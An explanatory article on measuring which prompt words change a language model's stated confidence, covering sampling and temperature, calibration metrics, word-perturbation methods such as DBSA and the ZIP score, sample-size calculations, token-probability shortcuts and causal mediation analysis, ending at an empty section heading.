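# Which words in a prompt cause a language model's stated confidence: token perturbation, repeated sampling and causal mediation analysis

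## What is a language model's stated confidence, and how could a word in the prompt cause it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, usually a question or an instruction, and the model writes a reply. If the user also asks in the prompt how sure the model is, the reply will contain a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". This is the model's stated confidence (many papers call it verbalized confidence), and readers take it as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Changing even a single word of the prompt can change the stated confidence, and researchers have begun to measure which words change it and by how much.

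Suppose a model is given this prompt: "You are a seasoned geographer. What is the longest river in the world? Give your answer and your confidence from 0 to 100." It replies "The Nile, 95". Would it still have written 95 without the word "seasoned"? One would hope so, because the word has no bearing on the length of any river.

The question matters because people and software act on stated confidence. Programs use it to decide when to withhold an answer and when to have the model correct itself (Dai and Wang, 2026, *Beyond 0–100*). In an experiment with 5,151 participants, confidence indicators changed people's first impressions of a response, although the effect vanished once they learned whether the response was correct (Augenstein, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). In a small study, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language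 Models*) held a model's answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again in equivalent words. If a program discarded every answer with a confidence below 80, the rewording would flip between 4% and 9% of its decisions, even though the answers were the same.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an imaginary model with a four-word vocabulary reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds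 that token to the text and computes new probabilities from the longer text, so an early draw affects everything that follows.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ the temperature, the probability of the token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the toy model has the probabilities above. At 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, so the program nearly always draws it. At 0, by convention, the program takes the most probable token every time.

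The confidence number is also made of tokens. When the model has written "The Nile," and reaches the place where the number belongs, it has some probability of writing 95, some of writing 90, and so on. Every one of those probabilities depends on all the text so far, "seasoned" included, and that is how a word in the prompt can cause a number in the reply. It may also act through the answer. Perhaps "seasoned" makes the model write "The Amazon" more often, and the number that follows "The Amazon" tends to be lower. (Telling such routes apart is the job of mediation analysis.)

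Since the model draws its tokens, one run with "seasoned" and one run without it tell us very little. Imagine 100 runs of each prompt, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Runs with "seasoned" | Runs without "seasoned" |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 30 | 40 |
| 95 | 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Mean | 93.0 | 91.25 |

The word "seasoned" raises the average confidence by 1.75 points. But if you pick one run at random from each column, the "seasoned" run will have the higher number only about 46% of the time. The two will tie 32% of the time, and in about 22% of pairs the word will appear to have lowered the confidence. The effect is a difference between two distributions, so a single run from each isn't enough to show it.

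Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, formally describes a language model as a family of probability distributions $P(Y \mid X)$, one over outputs $Y$ for each prompt $X$. To learn what the model would do with another prompt, we run it on that prompt enough times to estimate the distribution. This is infeasible for long essays, which have too many possible outputs, but feasible for a confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 100.

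Researchers must also choose which feature of the distributions to compare. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) defines a prompt's effect on the probability of an event in the output, such as the text being about politics. In the invented table, the event "the number is at least 95" has a probability of 60% with the word and 40% without it. If a program has its cut-off at 95, the word changes how often the number meets it by 20 percentage points, which is much more than 1.75 points.

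Setting the temperature to 0 shows only the most probable number, which can exaggerate or hide a word's effect. In the table, that number is 95 with "seasoned" and 90 without it, a gap of 5 points, although the averages differ by less than 2. With slightly different figures, the gap would be zero and a real shift in the probabilities would go unseen. In practice, replies can also vary at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on one large open model and got 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The replies varied because a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers,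 which changes the rounding errors. When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 replies were identical.

### Three measures of confidence

Researchers get a model's *stated confidence* by asking the model for it. A common form of the request, used in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), asks for the model's best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right. Others ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain the scale in varying detail. Dai and Wang described only the two ends, while the prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also explains that 70 means moderately confident. The model may instead choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which researchers then convert to numbers. Tian and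 colleagues did this in two ways, once using a survey that had asked 123 people what probability each phrase conveys, and once using how often answers given with each phrase had been correct on other questions.

Models use only a small part of whatever scale they are given. Dai and Wang tested six models on the 0–100 scale and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. So if "seasoned" has an effect, it will probably look like the one in the table, with some replies changing from 90 to 95, rather than a gradual shift from 91 to 93.

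Researchers can calculate the *token probability* of an answer without asking the model how confident it is. They combine the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long. An answer with two tokens of probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. The score reflects how likely the model is to *write* the answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right. It too depends on the text that comes before the answer.

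*Agreement* is the share of replies that give the same answer when a model is asked the same question many times. If 8 of 10 sampled replies name the Nile, the agreement is 80%. This method works with any model one can query, but it takes ten queries in this example, and a model can repeat the same mistake. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, for four of one model's nine wrong answers, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer.

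The three can disagree about the same answer, and none is obviously the true one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared signals on 50 hard science questions, using one small commercial model. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence. Both are weak, and with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

A hybrid method measures stated confidence through token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin to write its confidence as "0." and then reads the probability of each of the ten possible next digits. The paper classifies this as "token probability", which can be confusing because the tokens belong to the stated confidence rather than the answer. The method gives the distribution of stated confidence to one decimal place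 without repeated sampling. This is very convenient for studying the effect of a word, provided that the model's owner makes the probabilities available.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers to which it gives 80%, 80% are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90 for 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It states 60 for the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The model is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and spot on in the second. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

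$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here that gives $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. Two other measures are common. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

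Stated confidence became popular because of its calibration. After their initial training on large amounts of text, language models had token probabilities that closely matched their accuracy. But companies then tune their models on human judgements of which replies are better, which tends to make the match worse. Many companies also did not release the token probabilities. Tian and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, against 0.140 for its answer probabilities. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078. The answer probabilities were estimated from ten samples per question, so they measured how often the samples agreed. Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its answer probabilities on science questions, and Llama 2 gave mixed results. There was also a hint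 that wording matters, because GPT-3.5's trivia error rose from 0.068 to 0.131 when the researchers asked for its confidence in a second message instead of together with the answer.

Recent models can still state confidence that is far from their accuracy. In the tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62%, and it settled about 10% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was consistently underconfident on the questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

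Calibration is measured as an average over many answers, so even good calibration would not show whether the word "seasoned" changed the model's confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that reflects only how hard the question is and ignores the answer. It had a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.01 and a respectable AUROC of 0.83. They argue that a confidence score should also stay the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

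### Setting the prompt as an intervention

If someone searched a million old conversations and found that stated confidence was higher when the prompt contained the word "seasoned", that would not show that the word raises it. Perhaps people who write "seasoned geographer" ask easier questions, and the easier questions produce the higher numbers.

An experimenter can rule this out by taking one question and writing two versions of the prompt, one with the word and one without. This is an intervention because, as *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) explains, the choice of treatment does not depend on anything else that could influence the outcome. The experimenter doesn't need to know the mechanism inside the model, just as a randomized drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands its pharmacology. A model is in one respect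 a better subject than a patient, because the experimenter can run it afresh on either prompt as often as the budget allows, while a patient who has taken the drug cannot go back and not take it.

So a reliable difference between the two sets of runs is an effect of the edit. It is less clear that the claim of expertise in *seasoned* causes the difference, because an edit to a text always changes several things at once. Deleting the word also shortens the sentence, and replacing it with "experienced" means changing "a" to "an". In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on medical exam questions. It changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the patient's gender was switched and in 14.1% when a sentence was merely paraphrased, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for sensitivity to gender. Similarly, if changing "the longest river in the world" to "the world's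 longest river" moves the confidence as far as "seasoned" does, there is no reason to attribute the effect to the claim of expertise.

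## How is the effect of a single word on stated confidence measured?

Comparing many runs with "seasoned" to many runs without it shows what that one word does to the stated confidence. Doing the same for every word of the prompt shows which ones matter most. Published methods differ in the details, but the procedure has eight steps:

1. Divide the prompt into units, which may be tokens, words, phrases or sentences. Words are convenient because outsiders often can't see how a commercial model splits text into tokens.
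2. Run the original prompt $n$ times, at the temperature people normally use. Lowering the temperature would make the replies more alike, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it also changes the behaviour under study.
3. For each unit, make one or more edited prompts by deleting the unit or replacing it.
4. Run each edited prompt $n$ times with the same settings, each time in a new conversation. It is wise to mix these runs with those of the original prompt, in case the company updates the model halfway through.
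5. Extract the stated confidence from every reply.
6. Compute the effect of each edit, for instance as a difference between two averages.
7. Test whether chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.
8. Rank the units by their effects. The largest of 40 noisy estimates is usually an overestimate, so the top few deserve a second measurement with new runs.

### Choosing the replacement

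Step 3 decides what the result will mean. There are four common kinds of edit:

| Edit | Opening of the prompt | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | You are a seasoned geographer. | |
| Deletion | You are a geographer. | The word against its absence |
| Mask | You are a ___ geographer. | The word against a blank |
| Near neighbour | You are a veteran geographer. | The word against one of similar meaning |
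| Opposite | You are a novice geographer. | A claim of experience against a claim of inexperience |

The measured effect of a word depends on what replaces it. Suppose the average stated confidence is 93 with "seasoned", 91 with no adjective, 93 with "veteran" and 80 with "novice" (invented numbers). The effect of "seasoned" is then 2 points compared with no adjective, 0 compared with "veteran" and 13 compared with "novice". The zero shows only that "seasoned" and "veteran" affect confidence equally, and the claim of experience they share may still matter a great deal. Reports of a word's effect should therefore name the replacement. Deleting or masking a word can also leave unnatural text, which may itself affect confidence.

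### Extracting the number

Step 5 requires some care because replies don't always contain a tidy number. The software in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model for a probability between 0 and 1. It first tries to read the whole reply as a number. If that fails, it looks for a number after "Probability:", and then takes the first number in the reply. It discards values outside the range, including a 95 written in place of 0.95. The parser in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also accepts percentages and phrases such as "95 out of 100".

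Researchers commonly drop replies they cannot parse. Kim and Kang did so and lost about 10% of replies in their worst case. This is mostly harmless when describing one prompt but riskier when comparing two, because editing a prompt may change which replies are lost. For example, suppose the original prompt yields 70 replies with a confidence of 90 and 30 with a confidence of 55, for an average of 79.5. If an edited prompt makes the model refuse to answer in the 30 doubtful cases and changes nothing else, the remaining replies average 90. The edit then seems to have raised confidence by 10.5 points, although the model did not state a higher confidence in any reply.

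The remedy is to count refusals and unparsable replies separately for each prompt and to treat a change in their share as a finding. One can also calculate how much the missing values could change the average. If all 30 were 0, the edited prompt's average would be 63, and if all were 100, it would be 93. That range is too wide to show whether confidence went up or down.

### Expressing the effect as a number

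The simplest effect measure is the difference in means. It is in points of confidence, and its sign shows the direction. Another is the change in the share of replies at or above a program's cut-off. The third option is a distance between the two whole distributions. One such distance is the energy distance, which for confidence numbers $X$ from the original prompt and $Y$ from the edited prompt is

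$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

$\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$ is the average gap between a number from one prompt and a number from the other, and the last two terms are the average gaps between two numbers from the same prompt. If the edit has no effect, two numbers from different prompts are on average as far apart as two from the same prompt, so $E$ is zero.

The measures can give very different results, as three invented cases show. The first is the previous section's table of 100 runs with and without "seasoned".

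| Case | Change in mean | Change in share at 95 or above | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without "seasoned" | 1.75 points | 20 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Always 80 becomes 60 or 100, equally often | 0 | 50 percentage points | 20 |
| Always 70 becomes always 90 | 20 points | 0 | 40 |

The mean hides a drastic change in the second case, and the cut-off hides one in the third. The energy distance detects all three changes but doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell. For most purposes it makes sense to report the difference in means, along with a distance to detect changes that don't affect the mean.

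### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents the most fully developed version of the procedure for single words, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). DBSA applies to any text a model might write, such as legal advice, and needs no access to the model's internals.

DBSA is modelled on the derivative, which would measure how much the distribution of outputs changes when a word changes by a tiny amount. A word can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so DBSA takes the smallest step available and replaces it with a word close in meaning. In principle, the replacements are the words with the most similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text, so that similar texts have similar lists, but the researchers found that asking GPT-4 for synonyms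 worked better.

For each swap, the program collects 40 replies to the original prompt and 40 to the edited one, at a temperature of 1, and converts each reply into an embedding. It compares replies to the original prompt with each other to measure how much they vary without any edit. It then compares them with replies to the edited prompt, where any effect of the swap adds to that variation. For example, if pairs of replies to the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.92, but pairs with one reply from each prompt average 0.85, the swap has probably changed something. If both averages are 0.92, there is no sign of an effect. DBSA turns this comparison into an energy distance, using distances between embeddings instead of differences between numbers.

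A permutation test then checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. The program pools the 80 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates the distance, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. The program shuffles the replies rather than the similarities because the similarities are not independent. Forty replies make 780 pairs, and each reply belongs to 39 of them. Finally, the program averages the distances and the p-values over all the synonyms of a word and all the places where the word occurs.

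The researchers demonstrated the method on two prompts. One was a contract for developing AI software, where "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had large effects on the advice and "product" and "governed" had small ones. They took this as a sign that the model relied on the right terms. The other prompt described a patient with heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they took as a sign of stability. Nobody knows how much each word should matter in either prompt, so these examples illustrate the method more than they test it.

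They also ranked the words of a prompt by effect for seven models and compared the rankings. The correlations ran from −0.07 to 0.44, and GPT-4's ranking correlated at most 0.14 with any other. The models may depend on different words, or the rankings may correlate weakly because they are noisy. One would have to rank the words twice with the same model to tell the difference. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied widely with few samples and stabilized as the number of samples grew.

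Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that DBSA requires many samples and a good embedding, and that reliable neighbours are hard to find. In one of their examples, a prompt about insider trading, GPT-4 suggested replacing "trading" with "dealing", "stock-jobbing" or "market manipulation", the last of which is a different accusation. Sensitivity is defined as the change in output divided by the size of the edit, but the algorithm omits the division, so a word can score highly just because its synonyms are poor. Averaging the p-values can also hide a strong effect. If one synonym has a strong effect ($p = 0.001$) and two have none ($p = 0.5$ each), the average is 0.33, and the word appears to have no effect.

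A second paper by the same three researchers, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), extends the test to any edit of a prompt. They put "Act as" and a role before a health question and measured how much the replies changed, using a different distance measure from the first paper. With GPT-4, none of four medical roles had a significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for an AI conference) did. Yet the distances were between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles and only 0.32 for the comedian. A distance can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero even when an edit has no effect. It therefore has to be compared with the distance between two sets of replies to the original prompt.

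DBSA is simpler when the outcome is stated confidence, because the distance between 95 and 80 is 15 and no embedding is needed. Embedding the whole reply would be a mistake, since "The Nile, 95" and "The Nile, 60" are nearly the same text and may have nearly the same embedding.

### The ZIP score

DBSA measures a word's effect in one prompt. But many instructions are used with thousands of different questions, so a word's average effect across them is also of interest. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) developed the ZIP score to measure this in *Think or Step-by-Step?*. They wanted to know which words make instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step" improve a model's answers. ZIP stands for Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation, where "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples.

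For each word they made three kinds of edit. GPT-4 proposed synonyms and co-hyponyms (words from the same category, as "look" and "glimpse" both are), and they also deleted the word. They threw out edits that were ungrammatical or too far from the original in meaning, which left about nine per word. They then gave each edited instruction to the model with each question and checked whether the answer changed. With $N$ questions and $k$ edits of word $w$,

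$$\text{ZIP}(w) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_{tj}$$

where $d_{tj}$ is 1 if edit $j$ changes the answer to question $t$ and 0 if it does not. If a word has two edits and one of them changes the answer to the only question, its score is 50. For translations, $d$ is the change in a standard quality score.

Unlike DBSA, the method has passed a test with known answers. The researchers wrote 20 prompts, such as "Say the word green", in which one word determines the output. With GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score ranked that word first in 18 of the 20. LIME, an older method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, did so in 12. These are very easy cases, and a word that changes confidence by two points would be much harder to find.

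In the main experiments, which used 150 questions from each dataset, the most important word depended on the task. In the instruction "Let's think step-by-step", the most important word for GPT-4o mini was "step-by-step" on two sets of mathematical problems and "think" on a set of common-sense questions. Nouns made up 47% to 66% of the significant words, depending on the model. Scores were much higher on difficult tasks, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues concluded that instructions matter more when the task is hard. For example, "step-by-step" scored 28.4 on algebra problems, of which the model solved 68%, and 5.8 on school arithmetic, of which it solved 92%.

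Random variation may be another explanation. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.5, so answers could change without any edit to the prompt. If a model gives one answer 85% of the time and another 15% of the time, two runs of the same prompt disagree in about 26% of cases, and a word with no effect would have a ZIP score of about 26. Answers vary more on hard questions. On the algebra problems, "answer", "sure" and "right" in another instruction all scored between 26 and 28, as one would expect if much of each score were noise. To account for this when deciding which words were significant, the researchers ran the original instruction repeatedly and compared the results with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. But the scores themselves still include the noise.

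ZIP scores count both improvements and declines. For example, deleting "step-by-step" from one instruction improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy. To apply the method to stated confidence, one would replace $d$ with the signed difference in confidence, so that random rises and falls cancel out over many questions. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that changing one word at a time misses the combined effects of words.

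### How many runs are enough?

The calculation takes three quantities: how much confidence varies between runs, how small an effect one wants to find, and how many words one tests. Take an invented example in which stated confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points. With 30 runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{30} + \frac{15^2}{30}} \approx 3.9$$

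At the usual 5% level, a difference has to be about twice its standard error, here 7.6 points, to count as significant. If a word's true effect is 4 points, the experiment will detect it only about 18% of the time. The chance of detecting a real effect is called the power of a test, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For an effect $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per prompt is

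$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 15^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{4^2} \approx 221$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect half as large would need four times as many runs.

Testing many words requires more samples per prompt. If a prompt has 40 words and none of them has any effect, about two will still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each word must reach $p < 0.00125$. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.23 and $n$ to 466. With 40 edited prompts and the original, studying a single question takes 41 × 466, or about 19,100, calls to the model. A permutation test with 500 shuffles, as in DBSA, cannot reach this threshold. Even if none of the shuffles matched the real distance, the p-value should be 1/501, or about 0.002, because the real arrangement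 is one of the possible ones. Getting down to 0.00125 requires at least 799 shuffles, though shuffles take very little compute.

The same precision takes about a third fewer calls if the original prompt is run more often than the edited ones, because all 40 comparisons use the original's runs. About 1,700 runs of the original and 270 of each edited prompt are enough, for a total of about 12,500 calls. The extra runs of the original also lower the risk that an unlucky sample of it makes all 40 words appear to have an effect.

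To measure a word's average effect across many questions, it is better to add questions, if more are available, than to keep adding runs per question, which soon stops helping. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same set of questions, which works just as well for two prompts. The measured effect varies between questions partly because the true effect differs and partly because of noise, which shrinks as the number of runs $K$ grows. Suppose the true effect of "seasoned" has a standard deviation of 6 points between questions and, as before, the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting an average effect of 4 points with 80% power would then take 40 questions with 10 runs of each prompt, or 800 calls. With one run of each prompt, it would take 239 questions but only 478 calls.

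### Testing chunks before words

Another way to save calls is to make fewer edits. PIZZA, an open-source tool from Leap, can delete each token of a prompt or replace it with a fixed token or a near neighbour, then measure how the probability or meaning of the reply changes. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered a question about what a man would expect to find in a box labelled "pencils" after someone else had put an apple in it. The words "Answer in 1 word" scored up to 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the words of the label. The reply improved when the team changed that instruction.

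Editing one token at a time takes one edited prompt per token. PIZZA can instead use a hierarchical search, which *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduced for images. The search edits large, overlapping chunks first, splits only those whose effect is above a threshold, and repeats this with the smaller pieces down to single tokens. The threshold is halfway between the smallest and largest effects so far. If four chunks have effects of 1, 0, 2 and 9 points, the threshold is 4.5 and only the last chunk is split.

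Suppose only one word matters in a 64-word prompt, ignoring the overlaps. Testing eight chunks of eight words takes eight edits. Splitting the important chunk into fours, then twos, then single words takes two edits each time, for a total of 14 edits instead of 64. On images, Cooper and colleagues' search was over 20 times faster than existing black-box methods. The advantage disappears if many words matter. Leap puts the worst case at about four calls per token. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) also works from large units to small ones, using methods whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of units.

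The search has weaknesses when the outcome is stated confidence. The chunk with the largest effect always passes the threshold, even if all the effects are noise, so the search will find an "important" word in any prompt. That word should be retested with new runs. If one word in a chunk raises confidence by 5 points and another lowers it by 5, the chunk may show no effect and the search will discard both. Cooper and colleagues' version also counts only edits that lower the output, so it would miss every word whose removal raises confidence.

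### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

Repeated runs estimate how often the model writes 85, 90 or 95. If the token probabilities are available, they show directly how likely each number is, as in the previous section's method of reading the ten possible digits after "0.". *ConfTuner* (2025) does this for the whole scale by converting the model's scores for the tokens 0 to 100 into probabilities that add up to 1. One pass through the model per prompt is then enough to calculate the mean, the share above a cut-off or any distance between two prompts' distributions.

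In the 40-word example, 41 passes could then replace 19,100 calls. With no sampling noise, almost any edit will show some difference, so the test is whether that difference is larger than the one a harmless rewording makes. Very small effects can also be measured. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues altered a model's activations and asked it whether it noticed anything. In one condition the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. Detecting that rise by sampling, with 80% power, would take about 39,000 runs per condition.

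The average of all the numbers the model could give, weighted by their probabilities, is also more informative than the single most likely number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested this on models that grade other models' replies. The weighted average gave more accurate judgements than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

For models that write 95 as two tokens, 9 and 5, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) calculates the expected tens digit and the expected units digit separately and combines them. This is an approximation, because companies' interfaces give the probabilities of the units digit only for the tens digit that the model wrote. The method did about as well as repeated sampling at separating reliable answers from unreliable ones, but it could be too crude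 for measuring the effect of a word. Suppose a model writes 95 with a probability of 60% and 80 with a probability of 40%. The true average is 89, but the approximation gives 91 if the model writes 95 and 86 if it writes 80. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ by 5 points, more than the 4-point effect in the example.

Researchers can avoid this by using a scale on which the first token determines the confidence level. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a list of confidence phrases that each begin with a different token. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) keeps the numbers but compares the model's scores for high-confidence and low-confidence tokens. This comparison shows whether an edit pushes the model toward higher or lower confidence, but not by how many points.

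A more basic limitation is that one pass covers only one possible answer, because the number's probabilities depend on the text before it. If the answers are short, we can average over the likely ones. For example, if the model names the Nile 90% of the time and then states 94 on average, and names the Amazon 10% of the time and then states 84, its overall average is $0.9 \times 94 + 0.1 \times 84 = 93$. Fixing the answer instead would leave out any effect the word has by changing the answer. But if the model writes a page of reasoning first, there are too many possible texts to list. We then have to sample the reasoning many times and read the probabilities after each sample, which may lose most of the saving in computation.

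The probabilities may not be available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user obtained them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but not when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes a fixed reply from a closed model and uses a smaller open model to calculate the reply's probability under each edited prompt. This takes little compute and avoids sampling noise, but it measures the words' effect on the smaller model. The word rankings of different models correlated weakly in the DBSA experiments, so there is little reason to assume that the same words would matter for the larger model.

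## When does this count as mediation analysis, and what does mediation add?

Changing a word in the prompt and measuring the change in stated confidence gives the word's total effect, which is its effect through all routes combined. Mediation analysis also requires the researcher to name a mediator, something between the word and the stated confidence that carries part of the effect, and to control it. DBSA and the ZIP score control no mediator, so they measure total effects regardless of how many runs they use.

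A total effect can hide a lot. Suppose we ask a model for the longest river in the world and its confidence, addressing it as a "seasoned" geographer in one prompt and as a "trainee" geographer in the other. The results (invented again) are:

| Prompt | Replies naming the Amazon | Average confidence in the Amazon | Replies naming the Nile | Average confidence in the Nile | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
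| "seasoned" | 70% | 80 | 30% | 90 | 83 |
| "trainee" | 10% | 70 | 90% | 80 | 79 |

Changing "trainee" to "seasoned" has a total effect of 83 − 79 = +4 points on the model's average stated confidence. This small total combines two opposing effects. "Seasoned" raises stated confidence by 10 points whichever river the model names, but it also makes the model name the Amazon far more often, and the model states lower confidence in the Amazon under both prompts.

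### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from Judea Pearl, whose *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) includes an example with the same causal structure as ours. Doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes thrombosis (blood clots), but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely. The pill's total effect on thrombosis could therefore be small even if its direct effect is serious.

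Let $x^*$ be the baseline prompt ("trainee"), $x$ the edited prompt ("seasoned"), $M$ the mediator (here the answer) and $Y$ the outcome (the stated confidence). Subscripts show what the experimenter sets. $Y_x$ is the confidence under prompt $x$, $M_x$ is the answer under prompt $x$, and $Y_{x,m}$ is the confidence under prompt $x$ when the experimenter also sets the answer to $m$.

The *total effect* lets the answer respond freely to the word:

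$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}] = 83 - 79 = +4$$

The *controlled direct effect* holds the answer at one chosen value in every run:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,m}]$$

It is 90 − 80 = +10 for the Nile and 80 − 70 = +10 for the Amazon.

The *natural direct effect* changes the prompt but leaves the answers as they were under the baseline, 10% Amazon and 90% Nile:

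$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,M_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}] = \sum_m \bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,m}]\bigr)\,P(M_{x^*}=m)$$

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the model gives each answer under the baseline prompt. Here it is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 10 = +10$.

The *natural indirect effect* does the reverse. The prompt stays at the baseline, and the answers become what they would be under the edited prompt:

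$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,M_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}] = \sum_m \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,m}]\,\bigl(P(M_x=m) - P(M_{x^*}=m)\bigr)$$

In the example, the indirect effect is $70 \times (0.7-0.1) + 80 \times (0.3-0.9) = -6$. Adding the direct effect of +10 gives the total effect of +4.

The indirect effect has no controlled version. Fixing the answer blocks the path that runs through it, but there is no variable we could fix to block the direct path from the prompt to the stated confidence.

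If the Nile counts as correct, "seasoned" cuts the model's accuracy from 90% to 30% while raising its average confidence by 4 points. The indirect effect goes in the right direction, because the model switches to a worse answer and is less confident in it. The direct effect is unjustified, because it raises confidence with the answer held fixed, and the Nile is equally long under both prompts. The split therefore shows that the direct effect is the one to correct. The total of +4 understates the direct effect because the indirect effect partly offsets it.

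The direct and indirect effects hidden in the total are also easier to detect than the total itself. Under the previous section's assumptions, detecting the total effect of 4 points takes about 221 runs of each prompt, while the direct effect of 10 points takes 36 runs per condition and the indirect effect of 6 points takes 98. Researchers who measured only total effects could easily find nothing and conclude that the word does not matter.

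### Pasting answers from one prompt into the other

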